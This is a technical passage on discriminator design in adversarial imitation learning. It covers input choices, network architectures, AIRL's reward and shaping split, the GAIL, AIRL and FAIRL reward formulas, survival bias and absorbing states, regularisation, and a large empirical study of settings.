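A single image, like a single position, doesn't show motion. A photograph of a pendulum, for example, doesn't show which way it is swinging. Researchers therefore usually give the discriminator several frames at once. The image version of GAIfO uses three consecutive greyscale frames, and *Imitation Learning from Video by Leveraging Proprioception* (2019) uses four. Three or four frames show speed and direction but leave out most of what a person remembers or plans.

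In tests on images, GAIfO's policies performed worse than their experts, which had learned from exact measurements of the state. But GAIfO's policies matched agents that Torabi and colleagues trained from images using the true reward, so the shortfall may come from the images rather than the discriminator.

Images also contain more than behaviour. If the expert is a person in a kitchen and the learner is a robot in a laboratory, the discriminator can tell them apart by the background alone. One remedy is to convert the images into something closer to a state before the discriminator receives them. *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Video using a State Observer* (2022) trains a network to estimate the learner's joint positions and other measurements, whose true values are known, from images of the learner. The network then estimates the same quantities from the expert's video, and the discriminator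 compares transitions between the estimates. The estimates may be worse for the expert, because the network never trained on the expert's images, and a discriminator could use the errors to tell the two apart. *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints* (2021) places a preprocessor in front of the discriminator that compresses each image into a short list of numbers. The preprocessor is meant to keep information about the agent's progress towards the goal and discard differences in appearance.

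The camera's position also matters. In an example from Klein and colleagues, a kitchen robot watches a person chop vegetables. The side view shows how the knife moves, and the front view shows where the fingers are. The researchers train discriminators to compare the learner with the expert from several angles. They also prove that a learner can match the expert perfectly from every angle and still perform far worse, even when the angles together contain all the relevant information. The coin-flipping learner at the junctions shows how separate matches can mislead, because it matches the expert on each turn but not on the two together.

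### Feedforward and convolutional networks

The usual discriminator for states and actions is a small feedforward network. It joins the measurements into one list of numbers x, computes a layer of hidden values, and turns these into a logit and a probability:

h = tanh(Wx + b), logit = v · h + c, D = 1/(1 + e^(−logit))

Training adjusts the weights W and v and the offsets b and c. In a large study, Orsini and colleagues found that one hidden layer usually works best.

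In the alternating example, even with the right input, the discriminator needs at least one hidden layer to represent the difference between the agents. The input is two consecutive turns, with left coded as −1 and right as +1. Without a hidden layer, the logit is a weighted sum of the two numbers. Each turn on its own is equally common in both agents' data, so the best weights are zero and the output is 0.5 for every pair. A hidden layer lets the network respond to the combination of turns.

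For images, a convolutional network replaces the first layers of a feedforward network with small filters and keeps the final layers the same. Each filter computes a weighted sum over a patch of perhaps 3 × 3 pixels and applies the same weights across the whole image, so it responds to an edge or a corner wherever one appears. Later layers combine these responses to detect larger shapes. When the input is a stack of frames, a filter can subtract one frame from the next to respond to movement.

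### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network processes a run one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. With xₜ for the input at step t, the simplest version computes

hₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b), Dₜ = 1/(1 + e^(−(v · hₜ + c)))

At the junctions, the hidden state hₜ could store the last turn and whether the agent has ever repeated one, which is all the discriminator needs for a series of any length. It could also count the steps in a pause. But the network has to learn what to store, and information from hundreds of steps ago tends to fade because each update partly overwrites it. The Navigation Turing Test, a study of how people and programs move through a video game, uses six classifiers, some of them recurrent.

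A transformer connects distant steps directly. For each element of a sequence, such as a word, it averages the representations of the other elements, weighted by their calculated relevance. A causal transformer gives later elements a weight of zero, so it can classify a conversation after every message using only the messages so far.

Each of these verdicts covers the whole conversation up to that point. Adding their logits would therefore count the early messages many times over, but subtracting one logit from the next isolates the contribution of a single message. If Lₜ is the optimal logit after the user's message t, and the same chatbot talks to real and simulated users, then

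Lₜ − Lₜ₋₁ = ln(π_E(message t | conversation so far)/π(message t | conversation so far))

If the logit falls from −0.3 to −1.8 after a message, that message contributed −1.5. This change is the evidence from the action, without the evidence from the state that makes a sum of single-step logits misleading. *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) uses such a transformer on conversations with a mental-health chatbot and takes the change in the logit as the reward for each simulated message.

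A discriminator that only classifies finished conversations can use later messages to interpret earlier ones. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) uses ModernBERT-Large, a 395-million-parameter transformer that processes text in both directions. The model's training data contain one real and one simulated conversation for each task a user might bring to the chatbot, so it cannot use the task to tell whether a conversation is real or simulated.

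### Separating the reward from the shaping

All these networks are free to compute the logit in any way that fits the data. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), Fu and colleagues instead build the learner's policy into the formula:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s))

The program already has π(a | s), the probability that the learner gives to the action, so the network only has to learn f. At the earlier junction, the expert turns left 70% of the time and the learner 50%, and both reach it equally often. For a left turn, f would be ln 0.7, which gives the same output as before, 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5) = 0.583. Once the learner matches the expert, D is 0.5 for both turns, but f is still ln 0.7 for left and ln 0.3 for right. An ordinary discriminator that outputs 0.5 everywhere no longer holds any information about which turn the expert prefers.

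The researchers then split f into a reward term g and a shaping term made from a second function, h:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The shaping term rewards the agent for moving to a state with better prospects. Over a run, each state's h is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. These amounts cancel except at the start and end of the run, so shaping speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. For the same reason, demonstrations alone are not enough to determine how much of f is reward and how much is shaping.

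The distinction becomes important when the environment changes. In a maze, a reward that includes shaping might favour each step along the expert's route. If someone then moves a wall across that route, the agent walks into it. A reward for being at the goal would still be valid. Making g depend on the state alone moves the shaping for the route into h. Fu and colleagues prove that g then recovers the true reward up to a constant, and h recovers the value of each state, which is the reward an optimal agent can expect from there on. The proof requires a deterministic environment with sufficiently connected states, an expert that acts optimally for its reward, and a true reward that depends on the state alone. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also ties the result to this last condition, which human motives may well not meet.

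The experiments support the idea for artificial experts. When the researchers moved the wall of a simulated maze, only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently led a new policy to the goal. In another test, they learned a reward from a healthy simulated ant, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward learned to crawl with the remaining legs and scored 130, compared with 315 for a policy trained on the true reward. The policy GAIL learned on the healthy ant scored −59 and did not move forward.

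When the environment stayed the same, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well, and restricting AIRL's reward to depend only on the state could lower its score. On the HalfCheetah running task, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one.

### Turning denoising error into a probability

A feedforward discriminator can fit the demonstrations so closely that it gives little guidance elsewhere. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with an artificial expert whose actions follow a broken sine curve. GAIL's discriminator gave high rewards in a narrow band around the curve and an uninformative pattern beyond it. The reward from their method, DRAIL, fell gradually with distance from the curve, so it could still guide a learner far from the expert's behaviour towards it.

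DRAIL's discriminator is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. It learns to remove random noise from data by predicting what noise was added. Its predictions are usually more accurate for samples that resemble its training data, so the size of its error indicates how well a sample fits that data.

To classify a state-action pair, the program adds noise to it and asks the network for two predictions, one with the label "expert" and one with the label "learner". The errors, L_E and L_π, are the squared distances between the predicted and the actual noise. A softmax then converts them into a probability:

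D = e^(−L_E) / (e^(−L_E) + e^(−L_π)) = 1/(1 + e^(−(L_π − L_E)))

The logit is thus the error with the learner label minus the error with the expert label. If these errors are 0.9 and 0.2, the logit is 0.7 and D is 0.67. Training uses the usual cross-entropy loss on these probabilities. Scoring a pair takes two denoising steps, whereas generating an answer from pure noise would take many.

The comparison with a second label addresses a weakness of DiffAIL, an earlier method that used a single error L and set D = e^(−L). D therefore falls below 0.5 whenever L exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), however the learner behaves. If even expert samples were hard to denoise on some task, that classifier would reject the expert.

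Lai and colleagues compared DRAIL with GAIL, DiffAIL and other methods on six simulated tasks, including a maze, a car race and several robot tasks. DRAIL outperformed DiffAIL on five of the six. When the researchers doubled the noise in the starting and target positions on a task where a robot arm pushes a block, DRAIL still succeeded more than 95% of the time, while the best alternative, a diffusion model trained by behavioural cloning, succeeded about 79% of the time. With a tenth of the original demonstrations, DRAIL succeeded in more than 80% of attempts and the other adversarial methods in fewer than half. Ordinary behavioural cloning did best on a walking task, perhaps because that task seldom takes the learner into unfamiliar states. These figures measure how well the policies performed, so they are evidence that diffusion discriminators provide good rewards, but they do not show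 that such discriminators classify more accurately.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher*, argue that diffusion discriminators are slow and give poorly calibrated rewards for unfamiliar behaviour. They instead use flow matching, a related technique in which the network learns the direction that turns noise into data. They keep DRAIL's comparison of two labels but divide the errors by a temperature of 0.1, so a difference of 0.7 between the errors gives an output of 0.999 instead of 0.67. They say the temperature keeps the output away from 0 and 1, but for any given pair of errors, a temperature below 1 pushes it towards 0 or 1. Training may compensate by making the errors more alike, but anyone who wants to read the output as a probability should check it against held-out data.

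The flow-matching method achieved the best final performance on five of six tasks. On a task where a robot picks up objects, its performance barely declined as the noise increased, while DRAIL's dropped sharply once the noise exceeded 1.25 times the original level. The comparison doesn't isolate the discriminator's effect, because the flow-matching model also gave the learner example actions to copy.

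### Several agents at once

In traffic, each driver's input includes the behaviour of other drivers. *DecompGAIL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a scene in which a simulated red car drives realistically while a green car nearby crashes into a yellow one. The usual approach applies one shared discriminator to each car's surroundings. Human drivers rarely crash, so the discriminator gives the red car's surroundings a low score, and the red car's policy loses reward for a crash it did not cause. The problem grows quickly in dense traffic, because ten neighbours form 45 pairs that could behave oddly and twenty form 190.

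DecompGAIL scores realism towards the map and towards each neighbour separately. For car i, a scene score Sᵢ depends only on the car's own movements and the map. An interaction score Iᵢⱼ depends on the movements of car i and one neighbour j, and on their relative position. Neither score receives the information needed to detect a crash between two other cars. The reward combines them:

rᵢ = −ln(1 − Sᵢ) − Σⱼ wᵢⱼ ln(1 − Iᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = α e^(−d/β)

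Here d is the distance between the two cars. With the settings that worked best, α = 10 and β = 2.5, a neighbour at distance 2.5 has weight 3.7 and one at distance 10 has weight 0.18. Each car also receives a share of its neighbours' rewards, which discourages it from behaving realistically at their expense.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic. Each test gives the program one second of real traffic, which it must continue for eight seconds with up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Waymo's realism score combines measures of speed and acceleration, interactions between road users, and use of the road. All the policies began with behavioural cloning. These are the results on 880 validation scenes, where higher is better:

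| Training after behavioural cloning | Realism score | Collision score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7836 | 0.9667 |
| Ordinary shared discriminator | 0.7674 | 0.9494 |
| Ordinary shared discriminator with a smoothness penalty (R1) | 0.7776 | 0.9704 |
| DecompGAIL with the same penalty | 0.7861 | 0.9734 |
| DecompGAIL | 0.7889 | 0.9837 |

Adversarial training with the ordinary discriminator produced less realistic traffic than no adversarial training. Its scores also fell and became more erratic as the researchers included more neighbours, which fits their explanation. The smoothness penalty, which stops the output from changing abruptly, helped the ordinary discriminator but harmed DecompGAIL. The researchers suggest that a discriminator needs sharp boundaries to recognise a collision, because a few centimetres separate a near miss from a crash.

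Separating the scores was not enough on its own. When every neighbour had the same weight regardless of distance, realism fell to 0.7819, slightly below its level before adversarial training. Removing the interaction scores reduced realism to 0.7772. DecompGAIL came first on Waymo's 2025 public leaderboard with 0.7864, but the next method scored 0.7858, so the comparison with the ordinary discriminator is better evidence for the design than the ranking.

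Separating the scores makes it harder to judge a whole scene. Whether a driver should give way depends on the road layout and the other car together, but the scene score is computed without the other car and the interaction score without the map. A driver could therefore look normal on both scores and still take someone else's right of way.

### Inputs for a reward and for a judgement

A reward should respond to things the learner can change, and soon after it changes them. This favours using state-action pairs, short transitions and the change in the logit after each message. It also favours leaving out differences the learner cannot remove, such as the expert's body, the camera or a crash between two neighbours. A small feedforward network is the natural starting point. A diffusion classifier may be worth the extra computation when demonstrations are scarce or the learner often strays from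 them. AIRL is worth considering if someone will reuse the reward in a changed environment. If the expert's behaviour depends on memory, both the discriminator and the policy need access to the relevant history.

A discriminator used only to judge behaviour does not have to assign credit to individual actions, so it can use a recurrent network or a transformer to process the longest stretch of behaviour that the data support. That stretch may be short when there are few runs. With 50 test runs from each agent, for example, an accuracy of 60% on whole runs has a standard error of about five percentage points. AIRL is poorly suited to judging because it needs the learner's action probabilities, which an outside tester may not have. Its state-only reward term is also meant to capture the expert's goal and leave out how the expert pursues it, but habits of movement may be what distinguishes a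 person from a program.

Whether a judge should ignore the same differences as a reward depends on the question it has to answer. If the question is only whether a recording came from a person, the camera and the background are legitimate evidence. If it is whether the behaviour is human, both agents should have the same body, camera angle and length of run. The judge should then receive everything that remains, including actions without visible effects and interactions among several agents. Training one judge on single steps and another on longer windows can also help locate a difference. At the junctions, the first would score 50% and the second 75% or more, so the agents must differ in the order of their turns, not in how often they make them.

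## Turning the classification into a reward

Reinforcement learning requires a reward at every step, but the discriminator outputs only a probability, so a formula has to convert that probability into a reward. Most of the formulas in use give more reward for a higher D, but they differ in which departures from the expert they penalize most. The formula can also reward the learner for prolonging a run or cutting it short, whatever the discriminator has learned.

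### Four formulas and their divergences

GAIL's reward is −ln(1 − D). AIRL, whose discriminator has the learner's policy built into it, uses the logit, ln D − ln(1 − D). Other systems use ln D. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) added FAIRL, whose reward is −h·eʰ, where h is the logit. The same name can refer to different formulas. The 2019 paper, for example, gives GAIL's reward as ln D, so anyone comparing systems should check the formulas.

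The table gives the value of each reward at three discriminator outputs. It also gives the divergence that the learner minimises by maximising that reward, if the discriminator is optimal and every run has the same length.

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Divergence minimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D) (GAIL) | 0.105 | 0.693 | 2.303 | Jensen–Shannon |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) (AIRL) | −2.197 | 0 | 2.197 | Kullback–Leibler, learner from expert |
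| ln D | −2.303 | −0.693 | −0.105 | AIRL's divergence minus twice GAIL's |
| −h·eʰ (FAIRL) | 0.244 | 0 | −19.8 | Kullback–Leibler, expert from learner |

The entry for ln D follows by subtraction, because ln D equals AIRL's reward minus GAIL's. Against a fixed discriminator, a small policy update that raises AIRL's reward lowers the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and one that raises GAIL's reward lowers twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A small update that raises ln D therefore lowers the first quantity minus the second. All these distances are f-divergences, and Chirra and colleagues list this difference as an unnamed one.

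FAIRL's reward peaks at D = 0.27 and falls steeply above 0.5, so it does not reward the learner for passing as the expert. Instead, it pushes the learner to spread out from places it already visits too often. FAIRL performed much worse than the other formulas in the large study by Orsini and colleagues, and it also performed poorly in the experiments by Chirra and colleagues. Both teams suspect that the exponential term is the cause, because it can produce very large values.

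The choice of divergence matters when the learner cannot match the expert exactly. Suppose people pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, and never hit it. One learner always passes on the left. Another passes on both sides equally often but hits the obstacle in 1% of runs.

| Divergence | Always passes on the left | Hits the obstacle 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
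| Jensen–Shannon (GAIL) | 0.216 | 0.003 |
| Kullback–Leibler, learner from expert (AIRL) | 0.693 | infinite |
| Kullback–Leibler, expert from learner (FAIRL) | infinite | 0.010 |

Under AIRL's reward, a learner can pick up only one of people's habits without much penalty, but there is no limit on the penalty for behaviour that is absent from the demonstrations. GAIL's reward gives both faults a finite penalty. Ghasemipour and colleagues suspected that concentrating on some of the expert's habits might help when demonstrations are scarce. They instead found that most of these methods' advantage over behavioural cloning came from matching the states the expert visits.

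### Rewards for merely surviving

Many runs can end early, for instance when a robot falls over or a car crashes. Standard software adds no reward after the last step, so ending a run is worth zero. Whether the learner earns more reward by ending the run or continuing depends on the sign of the reward.

GAIL's reward is always positive, so an agent can increase its total by prolonging the episode, even with behaviour that the discriminator confidently attributes to the learner. A hundred steps at D = 0.1 give a total of about 10.5, compared with 6.9 for ten steps at D = 0.5. If the reward is ln D instead, it is always negative, and the agent can do better by ending the episode early than by imitating the expert almost perfectly for longer. Ten steps at D = 0.5 then total about −6.9, while a hundred steps at D = 0.9 total about −10.5.

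AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but its average over the learner's behaviour is never positive if the discriminator is optimal. That average is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the table, so it is zero only when the learner's behaviour matches the expert's. Early in training, when the two are easy to tell apart, the learner may receive large penalties until it finds a way to end the run.

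Kostrikov and colleagues showed how much of a learner's success can come from the reward's sign alone. They trained a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, with GAIL's reward and an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for everything. The robot therefore received the same positive reward, 0.693, at every step and learned nothing about the expert from it. It still reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed behavioural cloning, because a robot that stays upright scores well on this task. High scores on such tasks are weak evidence that the discriminator has learned to recognise expert behaviour.

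The same bias can prevent an agent from finishing a task. In another of their examples, the expert goes from a starting point to a halfway point and then to a goal. The learner reaches the halfway point, steps back to the start, and then goes through the halfway point again to the goal. The optimal discriminator for this learner outputs 0.5 for the step to the halfway point, 0 for the step back and 2/3 for the step to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, GAIL's reward gives the expert's route 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78. The step back earns nothing, because the discriminator correctly classifies it as one the expert never makes, but it lets the learner collect the 0.693 reward twice, which raises the total to 2.44 after discounting.

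Kostrikov and colleagues also found this failure with human demonstrations. People in virtual-reality headsets guided a simulated robot arm to a block as quickly as they could. A learner trained with GAIL's reward on 600 of these demonstrations failed completely.

### Absorbing states

To remove the bias, Kostrikov and colleagues extend every run beyond its end. When a run terminates, the program adds a step into an artificial "absorbing" state and another from that state to itself. An extra input, which is 0 in ordinary states, is 1 in the absorbing state, where all the other inputs are 0. The program does this for both the expert's runs and the learner's, so the discriminator learns an output for the absorbing state as it does for any other.

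The learner then receives the corresponding reward at every later step, forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, these rewards total 99 times the reward for one step. If D is 0.5 in the absorbing state, GAIL's reward there is 0.693 per step and the total is 68.6. The learner would receive the same total by continuing indefinitely at D = 0.5, so survival alone no longer gives it an advantage. Kostrikov and colleagues tried adding this total directly to the last step's reward, but training was much less stable than when the learning algorithm estimated the total.

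The discriminator can now account for the length of runs. Suppose the expert walks for 1,000 steps before a run ends and the learner falls after 50. Each run adds the same number of absorbing steps, so their share of the learner's data is about 20 times their share of the expert's. D is then about 0.05 in the absorbing state, and falling is penalized. If the expert instead finishes a task in 50 steps and the learner takes 1,000, D is about 0.95 and finishing is rewarded. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the people.

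Orsini and colleagues confirmed the effect on a larger scale. Without absorbing states, GAIL's reward did much better than the other formulas on five tasks where better behaviour leads to longer runs. This advantage disappeared once they added absorbing states. Chirra and colleagues let run lengths vary in a set of simplified video games and found that AIRL's reward and ln D did badly, probably because agents learned to end their games early.

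*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that a single absorbing state does not distinguish runs that complete the task from runs that end in other ways. A car that arrives and a car that leaves the road both enter this state and collect the same reward afterwards. In the paper's experiments, a version of the absorbing-state method that learned only from current behaviour also needed more practice than GAIL, perhaps because it had an additional state to match.

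### An offset that follows the discriminator

Another remedy is to add a constant to the reward. This has no effect if all runs have the same length, because every run gains the same amount, but if lengths vary, a positive constant favours longer runs. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to train simulated road users on recordings of real traffic. A vehicle's run ends when it collides or leaves the road, so a negative average reward encourages it to crash. An earlier system had added 5 to AIRL's reward at every step to prevent this.

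A fixed offset has different effects with different discriminators. Suppose the learner's logits average −4 against a weak discriminator and −7 against a strong one. Adding 5 gives averages of 1 and −2, so the vehicles with the better discriminator would have an incentive to crash. Konstantinidis and colleagues recalculate the offset c in each round of training, n:

c(n) = target average reward − average reward of the learner's samples in round n

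Offsets of 13 and 16 would bring both averages in this example to a target of 9. The discriminator still determines which behaviour earns more than the average, but its strength no longer determines how much the vehicles gain by surviving.

The researchers trained an existing driving model with each kind of offset. On one dataset, the adaptive offset reduced vehicles' collisions with other vehicles from 1.09% to 0.67% and with pedestrians and cyclists from 0.79% to 0.42%, while the distance from the recorded positions after ten seconds barely changed. On another dataset, collisions fell from 1.38% to 0.70%, but the average distance rose from 8.51 to 9.05 metres.

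When Konstantinidis and colleagues raised the target from 1 to 39, the vehicles crashed less and at first followed the recordings more closely, but beyond a certain point they moved further from what the real drivers had done. The best compromise between avoiding crashes and matching the recordings was a target of 9 on one dataset and 33 on the other. With a high target, simulated vehicles may therefore drive more safely than the people they imitate but be easier to distinguish from them.

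### Why a very accurate discriminator is a poor teacher

Even without a bias, the rewards have to differ enough to guide the learner. Suppose a robot that cannot yet walk tries two movements, one slightly closer to the expert's than the other. A highly accurate discriminator might output 0.001 for the closer movement and 0.0001 for the other. GAIL's rewards would be about the same as these outputs, and random variation between runs can easily hide so small a difference. Training the discriminator also does little to make it rank the movements correctly, because both outputs already contribute almost nothing to its loss. AIRL's rewards would differ by 2.3, but at −6.9 and −9.2 both would be heavy penalties, so the robot would again have an incentive to end the run.

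Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, explained why discriminators become so accurate. Real and generated images each occupy a thin surface within the space of possible images, and two such surfaces almost never coincide over any stretch. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that in this case a perfect discriminator exists and its output is flat around almost every sample, so it gives the generator no direction in which to improve. This is true however close together the two surfaces are.

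They also tested the idea by freezing an image generator partway through training and training a new discriminator against it. The discriminator's accuracy rose to 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even when the generator's images were already very good. The proof does not apply directly to GAIL, where the policy learns from rewards rather than from the discriminator's gradient. But recordings of behaviour contain precise measurements of joints and speeds, and a discriminator can use these to tell the learner from the demonstrator just as easily. The learner then receives almost the same reward for everything it does.

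A different reward formula can help. Chirra and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, write and recombine formulas, and trained learners with 200 of them on a simplified version of Space Invaders. They selected formulas by how closely the learners' behaviour matched the expert's. The best was

r = ½ · D · (tanh h + 1)

This reward lies between 0 and 1. At D = 0.5 it is 0.25, and at a logit of −2, which the researchers associate with nearly random play, it is about 0.002. GAIL's reward at that logit is 0.127, which is 18% of the 0.693 it gives at D = 0.5. The new formula brought learners 20% closer to the expert's behaviour than GAIL's did and raised their scores by 12.5%. It also outperformed GAIL's on average on games and simulated robots not used in the search. But it corresponds to no known divergence, so no theorem guarantees that the learner will converge on the expert.

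### Ways to weaken or smooth the discriminator

The more common approach is to restrict the discriminator. Orsini and colleagues compared seven regularisation methods, some designed for adversarial training and others borrowed from supervised learning.

| Method | How it works | Best setting in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | Adds λ(slope − k)² to the loss, where the slope is that of the logit at random blends of expert and learner samples | λ = 1; the best k varied by task |
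| Spectral normalisation | Divides each layer's weights by the most that the layer can stretch its input | Maximum stretch of 1 (the only value they tried) |
| Dropout | Sets randomly chosen inputs and hidden values to zero during training | 50% of inputs, 75% of hidden values |
| Weight decay | Pulls all the weights towards zero at each update | Coefficient of 10 |
| Entropy bonus | Favours outputs near 0.5 | Coefficient of about 0.03 |
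| Mixup | Trains on blends of expert and learner samples, with labels blended to match | Blends in all proportions equally likely |
| PUGAIL | Treats the learner's data as a mixture that already includes some expert-like behaviour | Assumed share of 70% |

The gradient penalty and spectral normalisation both limit how sharply the logit can change. If the limit is 1, the logits of two samples 0.2 apart can differ by at most 0.2, which could give outputs of 0.525 and 0.475. The discriminator's output can no longer jump from near 0 to near 1 between them. A learner that moves part of the way towards the expert then tends to receive part of the extra reward.

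Dropout instead keeps the network from relying entirely on a single telltale measurement, because any input may be missing at a given update. Weight decay keeps the weights small, which tends to keep the logits small and the output smooth. Orsini and colleagues had not seen either method used in earlier work on adversarial imitation, and their weight decay coefficient of 10 is far larger than is normal in supervised learning.

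Training the discriminator more slowly can have a similar effect. Without explicit regularisation, the best learning rate for the discriminator was 0.000001. The policy's rate was 100 to 300 times higher, at 0.0001 to 0.0003. The same low discriminator rate worked best with PUGAIL and the entropy bonus, which alter the loss but leave the network unrestricted. With the other methods, the discriminator's rate made little difference.

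### The study of 500,000 agents

Published systems usually differ in many details at once, so it is hard to know which detail produced an improvement. Orsini and colleagues therefore built one program with more than 50 adjustable choices and ran it on ten tasks. Five involved simulated robots that walk, hop or run. The other five used a simulated hand to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. Trained programs supplied the demonstrations for eight tasks, and human operators supplied them for one door task and one hammer task. Each task had 11 demonstrations, and the learner received only every twentieth state-action pair from them.

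In an initial experiment, the researchers drew 57 settings at random for each of more than 120,000 agents. They then removed the clearly poor options and trained more than 250,000 further agents, varying the remaining 43 settings. They also ran smaller experiments. They scored each agent by its average success at the task over the whole of training, which favours settings that help agents learn quickly. For each option, they reported the score that only 5% of the agents using it exceeded. This is roughly what an engineer could expect from the best of 13 random combinations of the other settings.

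Random sampling makes the conclusions less dependent on one set of defaults. For instance, fixing the discriminator's learning rate at a high value would make training without regularisation look worse than it does at a lower rate.

Discriminators with a single hidden layer worked best, and with artificial demonstrations the layer's size mattered little unless it was very small. Spectral normalisation was the best regulariser overall, but gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay were nearly as good. Learners did excellently without regularisation on the four easiest tasks, but it became important for the simulated humanoid and the hand. Rescaling the inputs to a standard range often mattered more than the reward formula or the learning algorithm, and whether it helped or harmed depended on the task.

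Starting from a behaviourally cloned policy helped little. The cloned policy was much better than a random one, but it deteriorated quickly once it began learning from an untrained discriminator and an untrained estimate of future reward.

### What changed with human demonstrations

Several of the best choices changed when people supplied the demonstrations for the door and the hammer:

| Choice | Program's demonstrations | Human demonstrations |
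|---|---|---|
| Discriminator's hidden layer | Size of little importance | Fewer units clearly better |
| Regularisation | Less benefit | More benefit; PUGAIL best |
| Discriminator's learning rate | Higher | Lower |
| Discriminator's input | States and actions usually better | Better without actions |
| Reward | ln D − ln(1 − D) | −ln(1 − D) |

Smaller networks, stronger regularisation and lower learning rates make it harder for the discriminator to memorise its data. Orsini and colleagues infer that the discriminator overfits more easily to the peculiarities of a few human recordings than to those of a program.

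They suspect that the results for inputs and rewards arose because the operators' runs varied in length, while the learner's were fixed at 200 steps. The learner might have to make the same movement at a different speed, which requires different actions, so a discriminator that receives the actions as input may penalise a difference that the learner cannot remove. GAIL's reward may suit this situation because its divergence is bounded, whereas AIRL's allows an unlimited penalty for a state that the operators never visited. These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them separately.

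The study also measured task success, not resemblance to people. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the human demonstrations score 1, the best final scores in the main experiment were 3.73 for the door and 5.55 for the hammer. Some people may have stopped before the door was fully open, and some of the hammer demonstrations probably failed. The settings that work best with human demonstrations may therefore not produce the most human-like behaviour.

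### Later evidence

No comparable study seems to have repeated the comparison of human and artificial demonstrations since, so it still rests on two tasks with one simulated hand. Later work has tested some of the other findings. Chirra and colleagues found a broadly similar ranking of the reward formulas, but different results for regularisation. On three simplified video games, they used the regularisation settings from Orsini and colleagues and measured scores on a scale where the expert, again a program, scores 1:

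| Regularisation | GAIL's reward | Chirra and colleagues' reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.32 | 0.80 |

Spectral normalisation, the best method in the earlier study, was by far the worst here with GAIL's reward, and using no regularisation worked best. The settings came from robot tasks and might have needed adjusting for games. Even so, the results suggest that an engineer should choose the regularisation together with the reward and the task. The traffic experiments with DecompGAIL also support this, since a smoothness penalty helped an ordinary discriminator but harmed one that scored each neighbouring car separately.

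### Changing the samples instead of the network

A discriminator can also become too accurate because of errors in its data. To teach a robot to move like a person, engineers usually record someone's movements and convert them to the robot's proportions. In the converted recording, the feet may slide or sink into the ground, which a simulated robot cannot reproduce. The discriminator can then recognise the expert by these errors and give the learner low rewards however well it moves.

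Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *PDM*, address this by replacing the recordings in the discriminator's training buffer. They train two policies side by side. A tracking policy follows the human recording frame by frame in the simulator, and its movements serve as the expert samples. A second policy performs the actual task, such as climbing onto a box, and earns part of its reward by resembling the tracking policy. Since both obey the same simulated physics, the conversion errors no longer give the expert away. The researchers also apply a gradient penalty, and for their real robot they use a reward that cannot be negative:

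r = 0.25 · (max(h, −2) + 2)

This gives 0 for any logit of −2 or below and 0.5 when the logit is 0.

The amount of randomness in the expert's actions affected how easily the discriminator could separate expert from learner. Zhang and colleagues used a fixed, well-trained tracking policy as the expert and varied the noise in its actions, while the learner's noise had a standard deviation of 0.05. When the expert had no noise, the discriminator's logits for expert and learner soon moved far apart, and its decisions depended heavily on a few inputs. When the noise levels matched, the logits settled near zero and the loss near 0.69, the value for a discriminator that can't tell the two apart, and its decisions depended more evenly on all the inputs.

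The setting that confused the discriminator most did not produce the best imitation. The learner followed the human recording most accurately when the expert's noise was 0.03, not 0.05, and at 0.1 the tracking policy never completed its movement.

Zhang and colleagues also compared PDM with AMP, which trains its discriminator on the converted recordings. The average logits of expert and learner were closest under PDM in all 12 movements, but this comparison is rough because each method used its own discriminator. PDM followed the recording more accurately than AMP on only seven of the 12. Its advantage was clearer when the robot also had a task to complete. In simulation with minimal task rewards, AMP failed to learn a forward flip or to climb a box, while PDM learned both. A real humanoid robot about 1.5 metres tall then performed both movements, climbing a platform 40% higher than the one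 in the recording.

The original movements in these experiments came from people, so the results are relevant to two of the findings about human demonstrations. Giving the discriminator the robot's actions made a negligible difference, as did replacing the reward above with GAIL's. However, both classes in the discriminator's buffer came from simulated robots, so it never compared a person with a program.

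### The cost to classification

All these measures help the learner improve, and most do so by making the discriminator's outputs less extreme. For example, the smoothed discriminator gave two samples outputs of 0.525 and 0.475. If the expert always produced one and the learner always produced the other, the optimal outputs would be 1 and 0. A cutoff of 0.5 would still classify every sample correctly, but someone who read 0.525 as a probability would conclude that the sample held almost no evidence of who produced it.

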